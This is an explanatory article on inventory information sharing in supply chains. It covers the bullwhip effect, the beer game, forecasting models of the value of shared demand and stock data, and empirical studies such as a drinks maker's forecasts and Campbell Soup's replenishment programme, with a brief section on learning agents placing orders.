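# Sharing or withholding stock information in supply chains run by learning agents

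## Stock, orders and the bullwhip effect

A supply chain is the series of firms that make a product and pass it on to the final customer, for example a factory, a distributor and a shop. Each firm or site in the chain, called a stage, keeps stock because goods take time to arrive and customers will not always wait. Each stage knows its own stock far better than that of the other stages. A shop can count the boxes on its shelves, but its supplier usually sees only the shop's orders. Sharing stock information means giving a trading partner access to those stock figures. Researchers have recommended some form of it since the late 1950s as a remedy for excess stock, shortages and erratic production, and Sahin and Robinson (2002) remark in their survey, *Flow Coordination and Information Sharing in Supply Chains*, that many people regard it as a generic cure. The firm that shares its figures may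 or may not gain by doing so. This question now matters for software too, because researchers let programs that learn by trial and error, or large language models, place the orders and, in some experiments, choose whether to disclose stock.

### A retailer and a factory

The smallest chain that shows the problem has two stages, a factory that makes one product and a retailer that sells it. The retailer is downstream, closer to the final customer, and the factory is upstream. The retailer orders once a week and receives the goods after a delay called the lead time. It incurs a holding cost for space, insurance and tied-up money on each unit left over at the end of the week, and a stockout cost on each unit that customers want but it doesn't have. Those customers either wait for the product, which creates a backorder, or don't buy it, which is a lost sale.

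Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, divide the retailer's period into three events. The retailer first decides how much to order. The goods it ordered one lead time ago then arrive. Finally, customers come, and the retailer serves them from stock and backorders any excess demand. It pays a holding cost on leftover stock or a stockout cost on backorders.

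When an order arrives, the factory ships what it can from stock, owes the rest, and starts new production, which has its own lead time. If the factory runs short, the retailer waits longer than planned and runs short itself some weeks later. A retailer that cannot see the factory's stock learns of the factory's shortage only when the delivery fails to come.

On-hand stock is what a stage physically holds. The supply line is what it has ordered but not yet received. The inventory position is on-hand stock plus the supply line, minus backorders.

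### The base-stock policy

Under a base-stock policy, a retailer orders enough each period to bring its inventory position back up to a target. The rule uses the inventory position rather than only the stock on the shelf because goods already on their way will arrive whether or not the retailer orders more.

Suppose that a shop sells 10 units a week on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and that the lead time is two weeks. Holding a unit for a week costs $1 and owing one costs $9. An order placed today arrives in two weeks and the next one arrives a week later, so the target has to cover three weeks of demand, or 30 units on average, plus a margin. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if future costs are not discounted, the best target covers demand over those three weeks with a probability equal to the stockout cost divided by the sum of the two costs, which here is 9/(1 + 9), or 90%. If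 demand is normally distributed, the target is about 37 units.

| Week | On hand at start, minus backorders | Supply line at start | Inventory position | Order | Arrives | Demand | Left at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 20 | 27 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 20 | 27 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 23 | 14 | 10 | 15 | −2 |
| 4 | −2 | 24 | 22 | 15 | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| 5 | −1 | 29 | 28 | 9 | 14 | 8 | 5 |

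Two busy weeks empty the shelf, and the shop begins week 4 owing customers 2 units. It orders only 15, because 24 are already on the way. A manager who counted only the shelf and wanted 37 units there would order 39, and would have far too much stock a few weeks later.

Each order in the table equals the previous week's demand. This holds for any base-stock policy with a fixed target, because the retailer replaces what it sold. The factory therefore sees customer demand unchanged but one week late.

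### Why orders swing more than sales

In practice, orders tend to vary more than the demand they respond to, and increasingly so upstream. This is called the bullwhip effect. Its usual measure is the bullwhip ratio, the variance of a stage's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. The shop in the table has a ratio of 1 in the long run, meaning that its orders vary as much as customer demand. Lee and colleagues report that Procter & Gamble found swings in its distributors' orders for diapers that consumer demand could not explain. At Hewlett-Packard, resellers' orders for printers swung more than customer demand, and the printer division's orders for integrated circuits swung more again.

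Their explanation starts from four conditions under which a fixed base-stock target is the best policy: the retailer does not forecast from past sales, supply is unlimited, there is no fixed cost for placing an order, and the purchase price never changes. If any one of these conditions fails, the retailer has good reason to place orders that vary more than its sales.

Forecasting can make a shop's orders vary more than its sales. A shop that normally sells 10 units sells 14, concludes that demand is rising, raises its stock target from 37 to 40 and orders 17. After a weak week, it cuts its order by more than the fall in sales. Longer lead times make these swings larger, and a factory that forecasts from the shop's orders multiplies the variance again.

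Batching comes from the cost of placing and shipping an order. A shop that orders once in five days sends nothing for four days and then orders a week's worth. The effect on the factory depends on when other shops order. The formulas of Lee and colleagues show this for twenty shops that each sell an average of 10 units a day with a standard deviation of 3. If their order days are spread evenly over the five-day week, the variance of the factory's orders is no larger than that of customer demand. If each shop picks its day at random, the variance is about 45 times as large, and if all twenty order on the same day, it is about 890 times as large. Orders often coincide because many companies run their planning on the same monthly cycle. Some manufacturers receive more than 70% of a month's orders in its last week.

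Rationing leads retailers to inflate their orders. Suppose two shops need 100 units each and the factory, which has only 150, divides them in proportion to orders. If both shops order what they need, each gets 75. If one orders 200 and the other 100, the first gets the full 100 it needs, and the factory overestimates demand at 300. Lee and colleagues prove that when every retailer reasons this way, they all order more than they would if supply were certain. When the shortage ends, the extra orders disappear.

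Price changes have a similar effect even without a shortage. In one of the paper's examples, a retailer raises its stock to 100 units when the manufacturer offers a discount, orders nothing for the next three periods while it sells down that stock, and then keeps its stock at 30 until the price drops again.

Sharing information helps with three of these causes but does little about the fourth. A factory that sees the retailer's sales and stock can plan from them and give less weight to the swings that forecasting and batching put into the orders. A retailer that sees the factory's stock has less reason to inflate its orders for fear of a shortage that doesn't exist, although Lee and colleagues concede that stock figures cannot settle who goes without in a real shortage. Steadier prices are the remedy for the fourth cause, stocking up during discounts.

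### Forrester, Sterman and the beer game

The bullwhip effect was studied before it had that name. Martinez-Moyano, Rahn and Spencer, in *The Beer Game*, trace the idea to conversations in 1956 and 1957 between General Electric and Jay Forrester, an engineer who had just become a professor of management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The company's household appliance factory in Kentucky would work three shifts, seven days a week, then lay off half its workers two or three years later. Managers blamed the business cycle. Forrester worked through the factory's hiring and stock rules by hand, week by week, and found that they would produce such swings even if customer demand stayed constant. His 1961 book *Industrial Dynamics* usually gets the credit for the discovery, but Lane (2022), in *Fons et origo*, argues that it belongs to Forrester's 1958 article in the *Harvard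 Business Review*. In a simulation in that article, retail sales suddenly rise by 10%, and the resulting swings grow and arrive later at each step upstream from retailer to distributor to factory.

Forrester's notebook exercise became a classroom game, known since 1973 as the beer game. MIT's Sloan School of Management now also runs it online. Much of the later research uses the game, with people or software as players.

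Four players form a chain of retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each starts with 12 cases of beer, and with 4 cases in every box of the shipping delay. Orders take up to two weeks to reach the supplier and goods take two weeks to come back, so a case arrives about four weeks after the order at the earliest, or three at the factory, which orders from its own production line and has unlimited capacity. Each week every player goes through the same steps:

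1. Receive the goods that have arrived and move the other shipments one box closer.
2. Look at the incoming order and fill it, together with any backorders, as far as stock allows.
3. Record the stock or the backorders.
4. Move the order slips one box closer to the supplier.
5. Decide how much to order.

Only the last step involves a decision. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and a backordered case costs $1.00. The four players try to minimise their total cost, and the team with the lowest cost wins a small pot of money. They may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees customer demand, which is 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 cases a week after that. The organiser announces 50 weeks but stops after about 36, so that players don't run down their stock as the end approaches.

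Customer demand changes once, from one constant to another. Sterman's *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), the working paper for a 1989 article of the same title, examined how 44 players in eleven games responded. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, four times what customers were buying, and their variance was 5.5 times that of the retailers' orders. Stock ran out and backorders built up, and then stock overshot. Teams' costs averaged ten times a benchmark that Sterman found by simulating a simple ordering rule under the same limits on information. These figures probably understate how badly the players did, because Sterman had records of 48 games and discarded those with serious bookkeeping errors, which tended to be the most volatile and expensive.

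To find the source of the trouble, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's orders:

order = expected incoming orders + α × (target − stock − β × supply line), and never less than zero.

Here α is the share of any gap that the player tries to close each week, and β is the share of the supply line that the player takes into account. A player with β = 1 counts everything on order, while a player with β = 0 ignores orders until they arrive and so keeps ordering to fill the same gap. The average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of their supply line. When incoming orders rose from 4 to 20, one factory player with β = 0 and α = 0.65 raised its own orders from 4 to 50, and later had 69 cases in stock. The settings with the lowest costs in Sterman's simulations were α = 1, β = 1 and a constant forecast, which amounts to a base-stock policy with a fixed target.

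Most players blamed the customers. Asked afterwards to sketch customer demand, the majority drew a wave.

Lee and colleagues doubt that error fully explains the swings. They point out that players do not know the pattern of demand, so a player who sees orders rise may reasonably expect more, and rational forecasting alone would then produce a bullwhip. That is a fair account of part of the swing, but it does not explain the low β, because the rational retailer in their own model counts every unit on order and changes only the target. The value of information depends on which explanation is right. If the swings come from forecasting, a player who could see true customer demand would have much less to guess. If they come from neglect of the supply line, a player will over-order even with a perfect forecast, as Sterman argues. The players sat around one board, so they could in any case see the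 stock piled up at the other stages.

### What is private, and what a partner could do with it

In a chain with no sharing, the only information a supplier gets from its customer each period is the size of the order. The customer's sales, on-hand stock, backorders, forecasts and promotion plans are private. The supplier also has private information, such as its stock, capacity and costs. Sahin and Robinson describe a scale from no sharing to full sharing, where each party has all the information its decisions require, with partial sharing in between.

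Orders can reveal more than the sender intends. If the factory in the example above knew that the shop kept a fixed target of 37, it could work out the shop's stock by subtraction. After the order in week 4, the factory still has 39 units to deliver, so the shop must be 2 units short, as the table shows. This stops working once the shop revises its target with its forecasts, orders in batches or pads its orders, which are the conditions that produce the bullwhip effect. Seeing the stock directly is therefore most useful under these conditions, because the orders then reveal the least about it.

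How a partner would use the figures is less certain. A factory that knows its retailer has six weeks' supply can postpone a production run and make something else. More ambitiously, it can plan stock for the whole chain instead of just its own warehouse, which Lee and colleagues expect to outperform separate control at each site. When goods are scarce, the factory can send them to the shops with the emptiest shelves. This helps customers but also gives each shop a reason to understate its stock.

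Stock information can also be used against the party that shared it. A factory that sees a retailer about to run out can raise its price, because the retailer is in no position to haggle. A retailer that sees unsold goods piling up at the factory can hold back its order and wait for a discount. A supplier usually serves competing shops, and if it reveals that one has sold out, a rival can raise its own price or advertise that it has the goods.

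The beer game leaves out most of these dangers because its four players share one cost, which firms normally do not, and nobody sets a price. When Sahin and Robinson ran the game with supply chain executives, the executives most often suggested giving everyone the final customers' demand and the stock levels of adjacent stages. When tried, this did not completely solve the problem if each player was judged on individual results, as managers are at most companies.

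### Learning agents in place of managers

A learning agent can replace a manager in such a chain. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes, such as its stock, its supply line and the latest order, into an action, usually the quantity to order. The base-stock rule is a policy that fits on one line, but a trained policy is more often a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers or more. In reinforcement learning, a computer simulates the chain for many weeks, scores each action with a numerical reward, typically the negative of the week's cost, and adjusts the policy so that actions with better long-run results become more likely. Agents resemble a beer game team if the designer rewards each of them based on the whole chain's cost, and separate firms if each is rewarded based only on its own. Designers can also train agents with everyone's data and then let each act on its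 own data only, which is called central training with local execution. If the designer lets agents send messages as an action, training shapes what they disclose in the same way as it shapes what they order.

Developers train a language-model agent on a vast amount of text and then usually train it to follow instructions, but they don't train it on this chain or its costs. The experimenter describes the role, the costs and the current stock in a written prompt, and the model replies with an order and often with reasons. Because the model has not practiced on simulated weeks, its orders depend on what it learned from text and on the wording of the prompt. It can also write to the other stages in plain language without further training, which makes disclosure easy to study and inaccurate statements just as easy to send.

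### Four questions about any disclosure

Whether people or programs run the chain, a stock figure can help or harm its owner, depending on who holds the information, who decides to share it, whether the other side can check it, and who gains. A retailer that knows its own stock and a supplier that sees the stock of several retailers have different things to gain and lose. In the beer game, the board shows everyone's stock and players have no say, but a firm can usually refuse to share, and a designer may decide for trained agents before they place an order. A sensor feed or a joint stock count is hard to fake, whereas a bare statement may be cheap talk, a message that is free to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Lee and colleagues urge retailers to share their sales and stock data with manufacturers, but admit that their analysis does not explain why a retailer should agree. The savings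 from a better-run chain could in theory be divided so that both sides benefit, but somebody has to negotiate the division.

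## A retailer that shares customer demand with its manufacturer

Some large retailers, such as Costco and 7-Eleven, give their suppliers daily sales figures for each item at each warehouse (Cui, Allon and colleagues, 2015, *Information Sharing in Supply Chains*). A manufacturer can work out a retailer's remaining stock from these figures and its own shipment records. Whether the manufacturer gains from the sales data depends on how much it could already learn from the retailer's orders.

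### How much sharing dampens the swings

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, calculate the size of the swings that forecasting causes. Their retailer does not know average demand, so each week it sets a stock target of L times its average weekly sales over the last p weeks, then orders enough to reach it. L is the number of weeks that the stock has to cover, which is one more than the lead time, so it would be 3 for the shop with the two-week lead time described earlier. Demand in each week is independent of demand in other weeks.

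When a new week enters the average, the oldest week drops out, and the average changes by the difference between the two divided by p. The order replaces the latest sales and adds L times that change:

order = (1 + L/p) × latest demand − (L/p) × demand p weeks earlier

Since the weeks are independent, the variance of the order is the variance of demand times the sum of the two squared multipliers:

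bullwhip ratio = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With L = 2 and p = 5, the multipliers are 1.4 and 0.4, and the ratio is 1.96 + 0.16 = 2.12. If a shop usually sells 10 units a week but sells 14 one week, it orders 15.6 units instead of 14. Five weeks later, when the busy week drops out of the average, it orders 8.4 instead of 10.

The formula is exact for a retailer that holds no safety margin. It is a lower bound for one that does, because the retailer also re-estimates the margin every week. Simchi-Levi's lecture slides, *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, show that for normally distributed demand a margin of z standard deviations adds at least z²L/p². A margin that covers demand 90% of the time (z = 1.28) adds at least 0.13 here. The model also unrealistically lets the retailer return excess stock for free, but simulations by Chen and colleagues suggest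 that this matters little.

A manufacturer supplies the retailer and has the same L and five-week average. If it sees only the retailer's orders, its ratio multiplies the retailer's, so the variance of its orders is at least 2.12 × 2.12, or about 4.49, times the variance of customer demand. If the retailer shares customer demand, the manufacturer uses the retailer's average. It orders what the retailer ordered plus the change in its own target, so the two values of L add up to 4. Its multipliers are then 1.8 and 0.8, and the ratio is 3.88.

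*The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter by the same four researchers, gives the formulas for longer chains. With L = 2 at every stage and p = 5, they produce these ratios:

| Stage placing the order | Demand not shared (at least) | Demand shared |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Second stage | 4.49 | 3.88 |
| Third stage | 9.53 | 6.28 |
| Fourth stage | 20.20 | 9.32 |

Sharing halves the variance at the fourth stage but cuts it by only 14% at the second, and it does not change the retailer's own orders. It cannot end the bullwhip effect, because every stage still revises its target whenever the average moves. In this model, a longer average reduces the effect more than sharing does. If the retailer and the manufacturer both average 20 weeks instead of five, the second-stage ratio falls to about 1.5, with or without shared demand. However, a longer average also slows the response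 to real changes in demand.

Chen and colleagues let the upper stages forecast from customer demand alone, although these stages must fill orders. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *The bullwhip effect under different information-sharing settings*, compare this with forecasting from both customer demand and orders, in a three-stage chain where demand depends on price. Using both always reduces the bullwhip effect more than using demand alone.

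### What the manufacturer cannot predict

Large swings are not costly in themselves if the manufacturer sees them coming. Caldentey, Giloni and Hurvich, in *Inventory Policies and Information Sharing*, argue that a supplier's costs depend on its errors in forecasting the next orders rather than on how much the orders vary. Lee, So and Tang (2000) had taken this approach in *The Value of Information Sharing in a Two-Level Supply Chain*. (Lee is also the first author of the 1997 paper on the causes of the bullwhip effect.) In their model, demand in one week depends on demand in the week before:

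D(t) = d + ρ D(t−1) + e(t)

Here d is a constant, ρ lies between −1 and 1 and measures how strongly demand carries over from one period to the next, and e(t) is a random surprise with standard deviation σ. Both firms know d, ρ and σ. Only the retailer sees D(t), unless it shares the figure.

Fangruo Chen (2001), in *Information Sharing and Supply Chain Coordination*, gives the simplest version, in which deliveries take no time. At the end of week t, the retailer expects to sell d + ρD(t) next week, and sets its stock target at that figure plus a fixed margin. The target has therefore moved by ρ times the latest change in demand. The retailer orders what it sold plus that movement:

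Y(t) = D(t) + ρ [D(t) − D(t−1)]

The multiple of the latest change grows with the lead time. For ρ = 0.5, it is 0.5 with no lead time and 0.875 with a two-week lead time.

Suppose d = 5, ρ = 0.5 and σ = 3, so that demand averages 10, and the retailer adds a margin of 4 units to its forecast. After a week with demand of 10, its target is 5 + 5 + 4 = 14. The following week customers buy 14 and empty the shelf. The new target is 5 + 7 + 4 = 16, so the retailer orders 16, which is the 14 it sold plus half of the 4-unit rise in demand.

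The manufacturer has to prepare for the next order. Working from the two equations, one finds that

Y(t+1) = d + ρ Y(t) + (1 + ρ) e(t+1) − ρ e(t)

Nobody yet knows next week's surprise, e(t+1), but the retailer knows that this week's, e(t), was 4, because demand was 14 when 10 was expected. A manufacturer that has seen only the order for 16 predicts that the next order will be 5 + 8 = 13. One that also knows customer demand subtracts half of 4 from that and predicts 11. If next week brings no surprise, demand is 12 and the retailer does order 11.

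Sharing thus removes one of the two sources of error. In Lee, So and Tang's calculation, the variance of the manufacturer's forecast error falls from (1 + ρ)²σ² + ρ²σ² to (1 + ρ)²σ². In the example, the standard deviation falls by 5%, from 4.74 units to 4.5. The safety stock the manufacturer needs to meet 90% of orders in full falls in the same proportion, from 6.1 units to 5.8.

The gain is zero when ρ = 0, because then the retailer orders what it sold. It is largest when demand carries over strongly from week to week, and Lee, So and Tang conclude that sharing can be worth a good deal in that case. *The Effect of Partial Information Sharing in a Two-Level Supply Chain* (Chhaing and Takeda, 2004) restates the formulas for any lead time. By these formulas, when ρ = 0.9, sharing reduces the manufacturer's safety stock by 10% if deliveries take no time, and by 22% if the retailer waits five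 weeks for its goods. If the manufacturer also waits five weeks for its own supplies, the reduction is only 7%, because most of its uncertainty is then about future weeks.

The manufacturer gets all of this gain. Lee, So and Tang assume that when the manufacturer runs short, it buys the missing units elsewhere at its own expense, so the retailer always receives its full order. The retailer's orders, stock and costs are therefore the same whether or not it shares. If full orders weren't guaranteed, a better-prepared manufacturer would also spare the retailer some shortages, but Fangruo Chen cites work by Gallego and colleagues showing that sharing demand is not always in the retailer's interest.

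When only some retailers share their data, the manufacturer can also learn about demand at the others. Chhaing and Takeda calculate how much uncertainty remains in this case. For two retailers of equal size with independent demand, data from one removes half of the uncertainty that data from both would remove. If the correlation between their demand surprises is 0.5, data from one removes three-quarters, because its sales help predict the other's.

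### Inferring demand from past orders

All of these gains depend on the manufacturer using only the latest order, but a real manufacturer also has records of earlier ones. Raghunathan (2001), in *Information Sharing in a Supply Chain*, showed by algebra and simulation that a manufacturer that uses its whole order history gains almost nothing from shared demand data if it knows d and ρ, as Lee, So and Tang assume.

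The retailer's ordering rule can be turned around:

D(t) = [Y(t) + ρ D(t−1)] / (1 + ρ)

If the manufacturer knows that demand was 10 in the earlier week, it can work out from the order for 16 that demand has risen to (16 + 5)/1.5 = 14. Its estimates approach true demand even if it starts from the wrong number. If it believes that earlier demand was 13, it calculates (16 + 6.5)/1.5 = 15, so its error falls from 3 to 1. The error keeps shrinking by two-thirds every week, to a third of a unit after the next order.

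The error shrinks more slowly when demand carries over strongly and the retailer's lead time is long. With ρ = 0.9 and a five-week lead time, about 12% of the initial error is left after ten weeks. Sharing looked most valuable under these same conditions, so it may still help at the start of a relationship or after the pattern of demand is disrupted, but its value falls to zero in the long run. Lee, So and Tang noted that sharing would be worth less to a manufacturer that studied past orders, but they left this out because the analysis was too complex.

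The manufacturer can therefore still find the retailer's stock by subtracting the order from the target, as it can when the target is fixed, even though the target here moves with demand. If the manufacturer has worked out that demand was 14 and knows of the 4-unit margin, it can calculate the new target of 16. The retailer ordered 16 units, so it must have sold out.

### When orders hide demand

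The inference works because each new order reduces the error in the manufacturer's estimate, but with a different pattern of demand, each order can increase it. Suppose that ρ = −0.8, so that strong and weak weeks tend to alternate, as they might if customers stock up and then stay away. The retailer's order is then 0.2 times the latest demand plus 0.8 times the previous week's demand. To recover the latest demand, the manufacturer has to multiply the order by 5 and subtract 4 times its estimate for the previous week. An initial error of 1 unit therefore grows to 4, then 16, then 64.

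Time-series researchers call orders invertible if the manufacturer can recover the retailer's demand surprises from them, and non-invertible otherwise. In *Information Sharing in a Supply Chain Under ARMA Demand*, Gaur, Giloni and Seshadri (2005) worked out when each occurs in autoregressive moving-average (ARMA) models, where demand depends on past demand and past surprises. For some parameter values, the manufacturer does best to infer demand from orders and sharing adds nothing, while for others it cannot infer demand and benefits if the retailer shares it. Knowing demand, whether by inferring it or being told, reduces the manufacturer's safety stock by 16.0% on average in the simplest model of this type. Cui and colleagues report that sharing has no value for 75% of the parameter values in that model.

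Gaur and colleagues also describe a third group, in which the manufacturer needs more safety stock when it infers or receives demand figures than when it uses only the most recent orders. This is puzzling, because a manufacturer that made the best use of its information could always ignore the extra figures. The result presumably reflects the forecasting methods they compared. Giloni, Hurvich and Seshadri (2009), in *Forecasting and Information Sharing in Supply Chains Under Quasi-ARMA Demand*, say that the 2005 paper did not use the best available forecast for orders that hide demand, and they provide that forecast.

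With that correction, the gain from sharing has no upper limit. Suppose the retailer's order this week responds only to demand surprises from earlier weeks. A manufacturer that receives the surprises as they occur may know the next order exactly, while one that sees only orders has to guess. In the published version, *Forecasting and information sharing in supply chains under ARMA demand* (2014), Giloni and colleagues show that a manufacturer can tell from the parameters of the retailer's order model alone whether shared demand would help, so it can check before paying for a data link.

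The retailer's ordering rule matters as much as the pattern of demand, and the retailer can choose the rule. If demand is independent from week to week and the retailer places each order a week late, sharing its sales lets the manufacturer know every order a week ahead, with no forecast error. But because of the delay, the retailer's stock absorbs two weeks of demand instead of one, so its standard deviation rises by 41%. In the model of Caldentey and colleagues, orders can likewise be perfectly predictable with full sharing, but the volatility of the retailer's stock rises by 41%. Without sharing, only constant orders would be perfectly predictable, and they would let the retailer's stock drift without limit.

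This gives sharing a value that Raghunathan's argument does not cover, because the retailer orders differently once it shares. But the retailer bears the cost of the bigger swings in its stock. Caldentey and colleagues assume that the retailer benefits in return, because a supplier with lower costs will charge a lower wholesale price.

### A test on juice and sports drinks

These models lead to different conclusions about whether sharing has any value, and all of them assume that the retailer follows its ordering rule exactly. Cui and colleagues had the data to test this. An American maker of drinks and snacks, dissatisfied with its forecasts, had collected data from one of its largest retail customers and asked the researchers how much the data would help. The data covered 126 weeks between 2009 and 2011 and included the retailer's orders, its prices and its shipments from distribution centres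 to its own shops. The researchers treated these shipments as sales.

They focused on 14 orange juices and sports drinks that the retailer rarely discounted, because promotions make both demand and ordering rules irregular. All 14 showed the bullwhip effect, with orders 2.4 to 4.5 times as variable as sales. For each of the last 26 weeks, the researchers forecast the next week's order in two ways. One method used only past orders, as the company did. The other also used past sales and the retailer's ordering rule, which the researchers learned by interviewing the planner who placed the orders.

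The average error fell from 56.45% of the order to 33.36%. Two small orange juice products inflate both figures, because a few tiny orders produced very large percentage errors. Without these two products, the average error fell from about 40% to 26%. The mean squared error fell for every product, by between 7.1% and 81.1%. The company considered a 10% improvement important and a 30% improvement very significant.

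Under Gaur and colleagues' condition, sales data should not have helped for 10 of the 14 products, because the retailer's rule was invertible and its orders should already have revealed demand. But for one orange juice in this group, sales data reduced the error from 42.7% to 29.8%.

Cui and colleagues attribute the gap to the planner's departures from the rule. The planner aims for a fixed number of days' stock and closes part of any difference from that target each week, but may round an order up to fill a truck, or order extra on a Friday to be safe over the weekend. These departures made up between 60% and 90% of the combined variance of departures and demand surprises.

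Departures prevent the manufacturer from inferring demand from orders because they affect later orders differently than changes in demand do. In the earlier example, an order for 16 meant that customers had bought 14 units, and the manufacturer could expect an order for 11 next. If customers had instead bought the usual 10 and the planner had added 6 to fill a truck, the shop would have 6 units too many and would probably order only 4 the following week. The manufacturer needs to see sales as well as the order to tell these cases apart. Cui and colleagues prove that sharing has a positive value whenever both demand surprises and departures occur, except in the trivial case where a retailer with independent demand just reorders what it sold.

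The gain was larger for products whose demand drifts. For the sports drinks, whose sales follow the weather and the sporting calendar, the mean squared error fell by 45% to 81%. For four of the six orange juices, which people drink every day, it fell by 7% to 29%. This fits Lee, So and Tang's view that sharing matters most when demand is correlated over time, although the mechanism is different.

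The study covers one retailer and measures forecast errors rather than money. It does not measure any gain to the retailer. The researchers had only weekly totals, so part of what they count as a departure may be a daily ordering pattern they could not see. But a manufacturer with the same weekly figures could not see that pattern either, and the study concerns the manufacturer's forecast.

### From sales to stock

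Cui and colleagues never received the retailer's stock figures. They calculated them from the fact that goods do not vanish:

stock this week = stock last week + goods received − sales

A manufacturer can do the same, because it knows what it delivered. It needs one stock count to start from, and theft, damage and recording errors will gradually make the running total less accurate. It must also be the retailer's only source of the product, as it was in this case. Sales figures understate demand when the shelf is empty, but this retailer almost never ran out.

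If the retailer follows an ordering rule that the manufacturer knows, the manufacturer can instead work out the retailer's stock by subtracting the order from the target, which requires no starting count. When the retailer's planner departs from the rule, this method fails and the running total is more reliable.

The retailer's stock accounted for much of what the manufacturer could gain from the data. Cui and colleagues also tried statistical methods that used sales and past orders but ignored the ordering rule. The best of these had an average error of 42.18%, compared with 33.36% for the method that used the rule. About half of the total improvement came from the sales data and half from knowing the rule, which ties each order to the stock left from the previous week. The researchers caution that a stock figure helps with forecasting only if the forecaster knows how the planner responds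 to it.

A retailer that wants to keep its stock private must therefore also withhold its sales figures. Even then, the more closely its planner follows a rule the manufacturer knows, the less privacy the retailer gains from withholding them.

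## A supplier that can see several retailers' stock

A supplier can use a customer's stock data to predict that customer's next order. If it has several customers, it can also use the data to decide which to supply first when there is not enough for everyone. Cachon and Fisher (2000), in *Supply Chain Inventory Management and the Value of Shared Information*, estimated the combined value of these two uses.

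Their chain has one supplier and a number of identical retailers that sell one product. Customer demand is random, with a constant average, and is independent across retailers and weeks. Unmet demand is backordered. The researchers look for rules that keep the chain's total cost low, as a central planner would, counting everyone's holding costs and the retailers' backorder costs.

The retailers must order in batches, such as a pallet of 12 units, so the supplier can infer their stock only roughly from their orders. If they could order single units, their orders would match sales with demand like this, and the supplier would learn nothing new from stock figures.

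### Orders only, or orders and stock

Each retailer has a reorder point. When its inventory position falls to or below it, the retailer orders the fewest batches that will bring the position back above that point. Suppose the reorder point is 20 and a batch is 12 units. A shop whose position falls to 18 orders one batch, and one whose position falls to 7 orders two. When the supplier receives an order for one batch, it can work out that the shop's position was between 9 and 20 before the order.

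The retailers follow this rule under both of the policies that Cachon and Fisher compare. Only the supplier's behaviour differs.

Under the orders-only policy, the supplier has a reorder point too, and buys more from an outside source when its own inventory position falls that far. Under the full-information policy, it also sees every retailer's stock and can buy before the orders come in. Say two retailers have ordered nothing this week. If both have positions of 32, they will probably order nothing for another week. If both have positions of 21, each will order as soon as it sells one more unit. The orders-only supplier does the same thing in both cases. For each additional set of batches, the full-information supplier weighs the cost of holding it against the delay it would spare the retailers.

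The supplier's other use for the data is to allocate stock by need when it runs short. Suppose shop A has 20 units and shop B has 10, with nothing on the way to either. Both are at or below the reorder point of 20, so each orders one batch. The supplier has only one batch left and expects the next in a week. Goods take a week to reach a shop, and each shop sells 10 units a week. As in the earlier example, holding a unit costs $1 a week and owing one costs $9 a week.

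| | Shop A | Shop B | Cost for the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock now | 20 | 10 | |
| End of week 1, either way | 10 | 0 | $10 |
| End of week 2, if A got the batch | 12 | −10 | $102 |
| End of week 2, if B got the batch | 0 | 2 | $2 |

The shop that misses out gets the next batch a week later, so the choice affects only the second week. A supplier that sees the stock sends the batch to B. One that sees only two identical orders has to pick at random, which costs $52 on average.

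The orders-only supplier in the model takes some account of need, since a retailer that orders a lot presumably needs the goods most. Under its rule, as Fangruo Chen explains, the first batch in a three-batch order has priority three, the second has priority two and the last has priority one, and the supplier ships the highest-priority batches first. But this ranking is fixed when the orders arrive. If the supplier then has nothing to ship for a week, and in that week retailer A sells out while retailer B sells nothing, only a supplier with current stock data will know to send the first batch to A.

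### Small savings from data, large ones from speed

Cachon and Fisher calculated costs under both policies for 768 combinations of costs, lead times, batch sizes and other settings. Full information lowered the chain's costs by 2.2% on average and by 12.1% at most.

A better policy might save more with the same data, but the best one is difficult to find. *A 5/2 Guarantee for Echelon Stock (s,S) Policies in One-Warehouse Multi-Retailer Systems* (2026) describes such systems as hard even when demand at each retailer is independent of the others. Cachon and Fisher therefore used simulation to find a lower bound on the cost of any policy. The bound was 3.4% below the orders-only cost on average, and never more than 13.8% below it, so a better policy than theirs could save little more.

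Other changes saved far more. Cutting lead times nearly in half (from five periods to three, according to Sahin and Robinson) reduced costs by 21% on average, and halving batches reduced them by 22%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the model counts only holding and backorder costs. It leaves out the cost of processing and shipping twice as many orders when a firm halves its batches. Cachon and Fisher respond that the technology that carries stock data also makes orders faster and cheaper to process.

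The result surprised the researchers, who had expected to show that sharing was valuable. Their explanation appears in *Study* (2000), a press release from INFORMS, the society of operations researchers that published the paper. A retailer's data are most useful to the supplier when the retailer's stock is nearing the level at which the supplier ought to buy more, but this is also when the retailer is about to order. In the example, a shop with a position of 21 and sales of 10 a week will order within a day or so, so seeing its stock gives the supplier only that much warning. Even without seeing the stock, the supplier receives an order from the shop about every eight days.

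Sahin and Robinson describe a comparison by Bourland, Powell and Pyke (1996) that supports this explanation. An assembly plant buys parts from a supplier, and both order at the same fixed interval. If they order on the same day, daily reports of the plant's demand don't change stock at either the plant or the supplier. If the supplier has to order some days before the plant does, the reports cut the supplier's stock by 26% to 62%.

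### Campbell Soup's retailers

Some figures from industry look much larger than 2.2%. In a Campbell Soup programme in the 1990s, grocery retailers reported the stock in their distribution centres every weekday morning, and Campbell decided what to send them. In early tests with four retailers, this stock fell by half, while the share of demand that the centres met from stock rose from 98.7% to 99.5%. Cachon and Fisher (1997), in *Campbell Soup's Continuous Replenishment Program*, designed their own forecasting and ordering rules and simulated them on the second half of a year's records from four retailers. The rules needed 66% less stock than the retailers had carried. Cachon and Fisher estimated the saving at about 1.2% of what the retailers paid for their goods, which is a lot in a business with thin margins.

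This is weak evidence for sharing. A retailer already knows its own stock, and Cachon and Fisher conclude that the retailers could have made the same savings by using the better rules themselves. Allocating soup by need contributed almost nothing to the savings, because Campbell usually had enough to fill any order.

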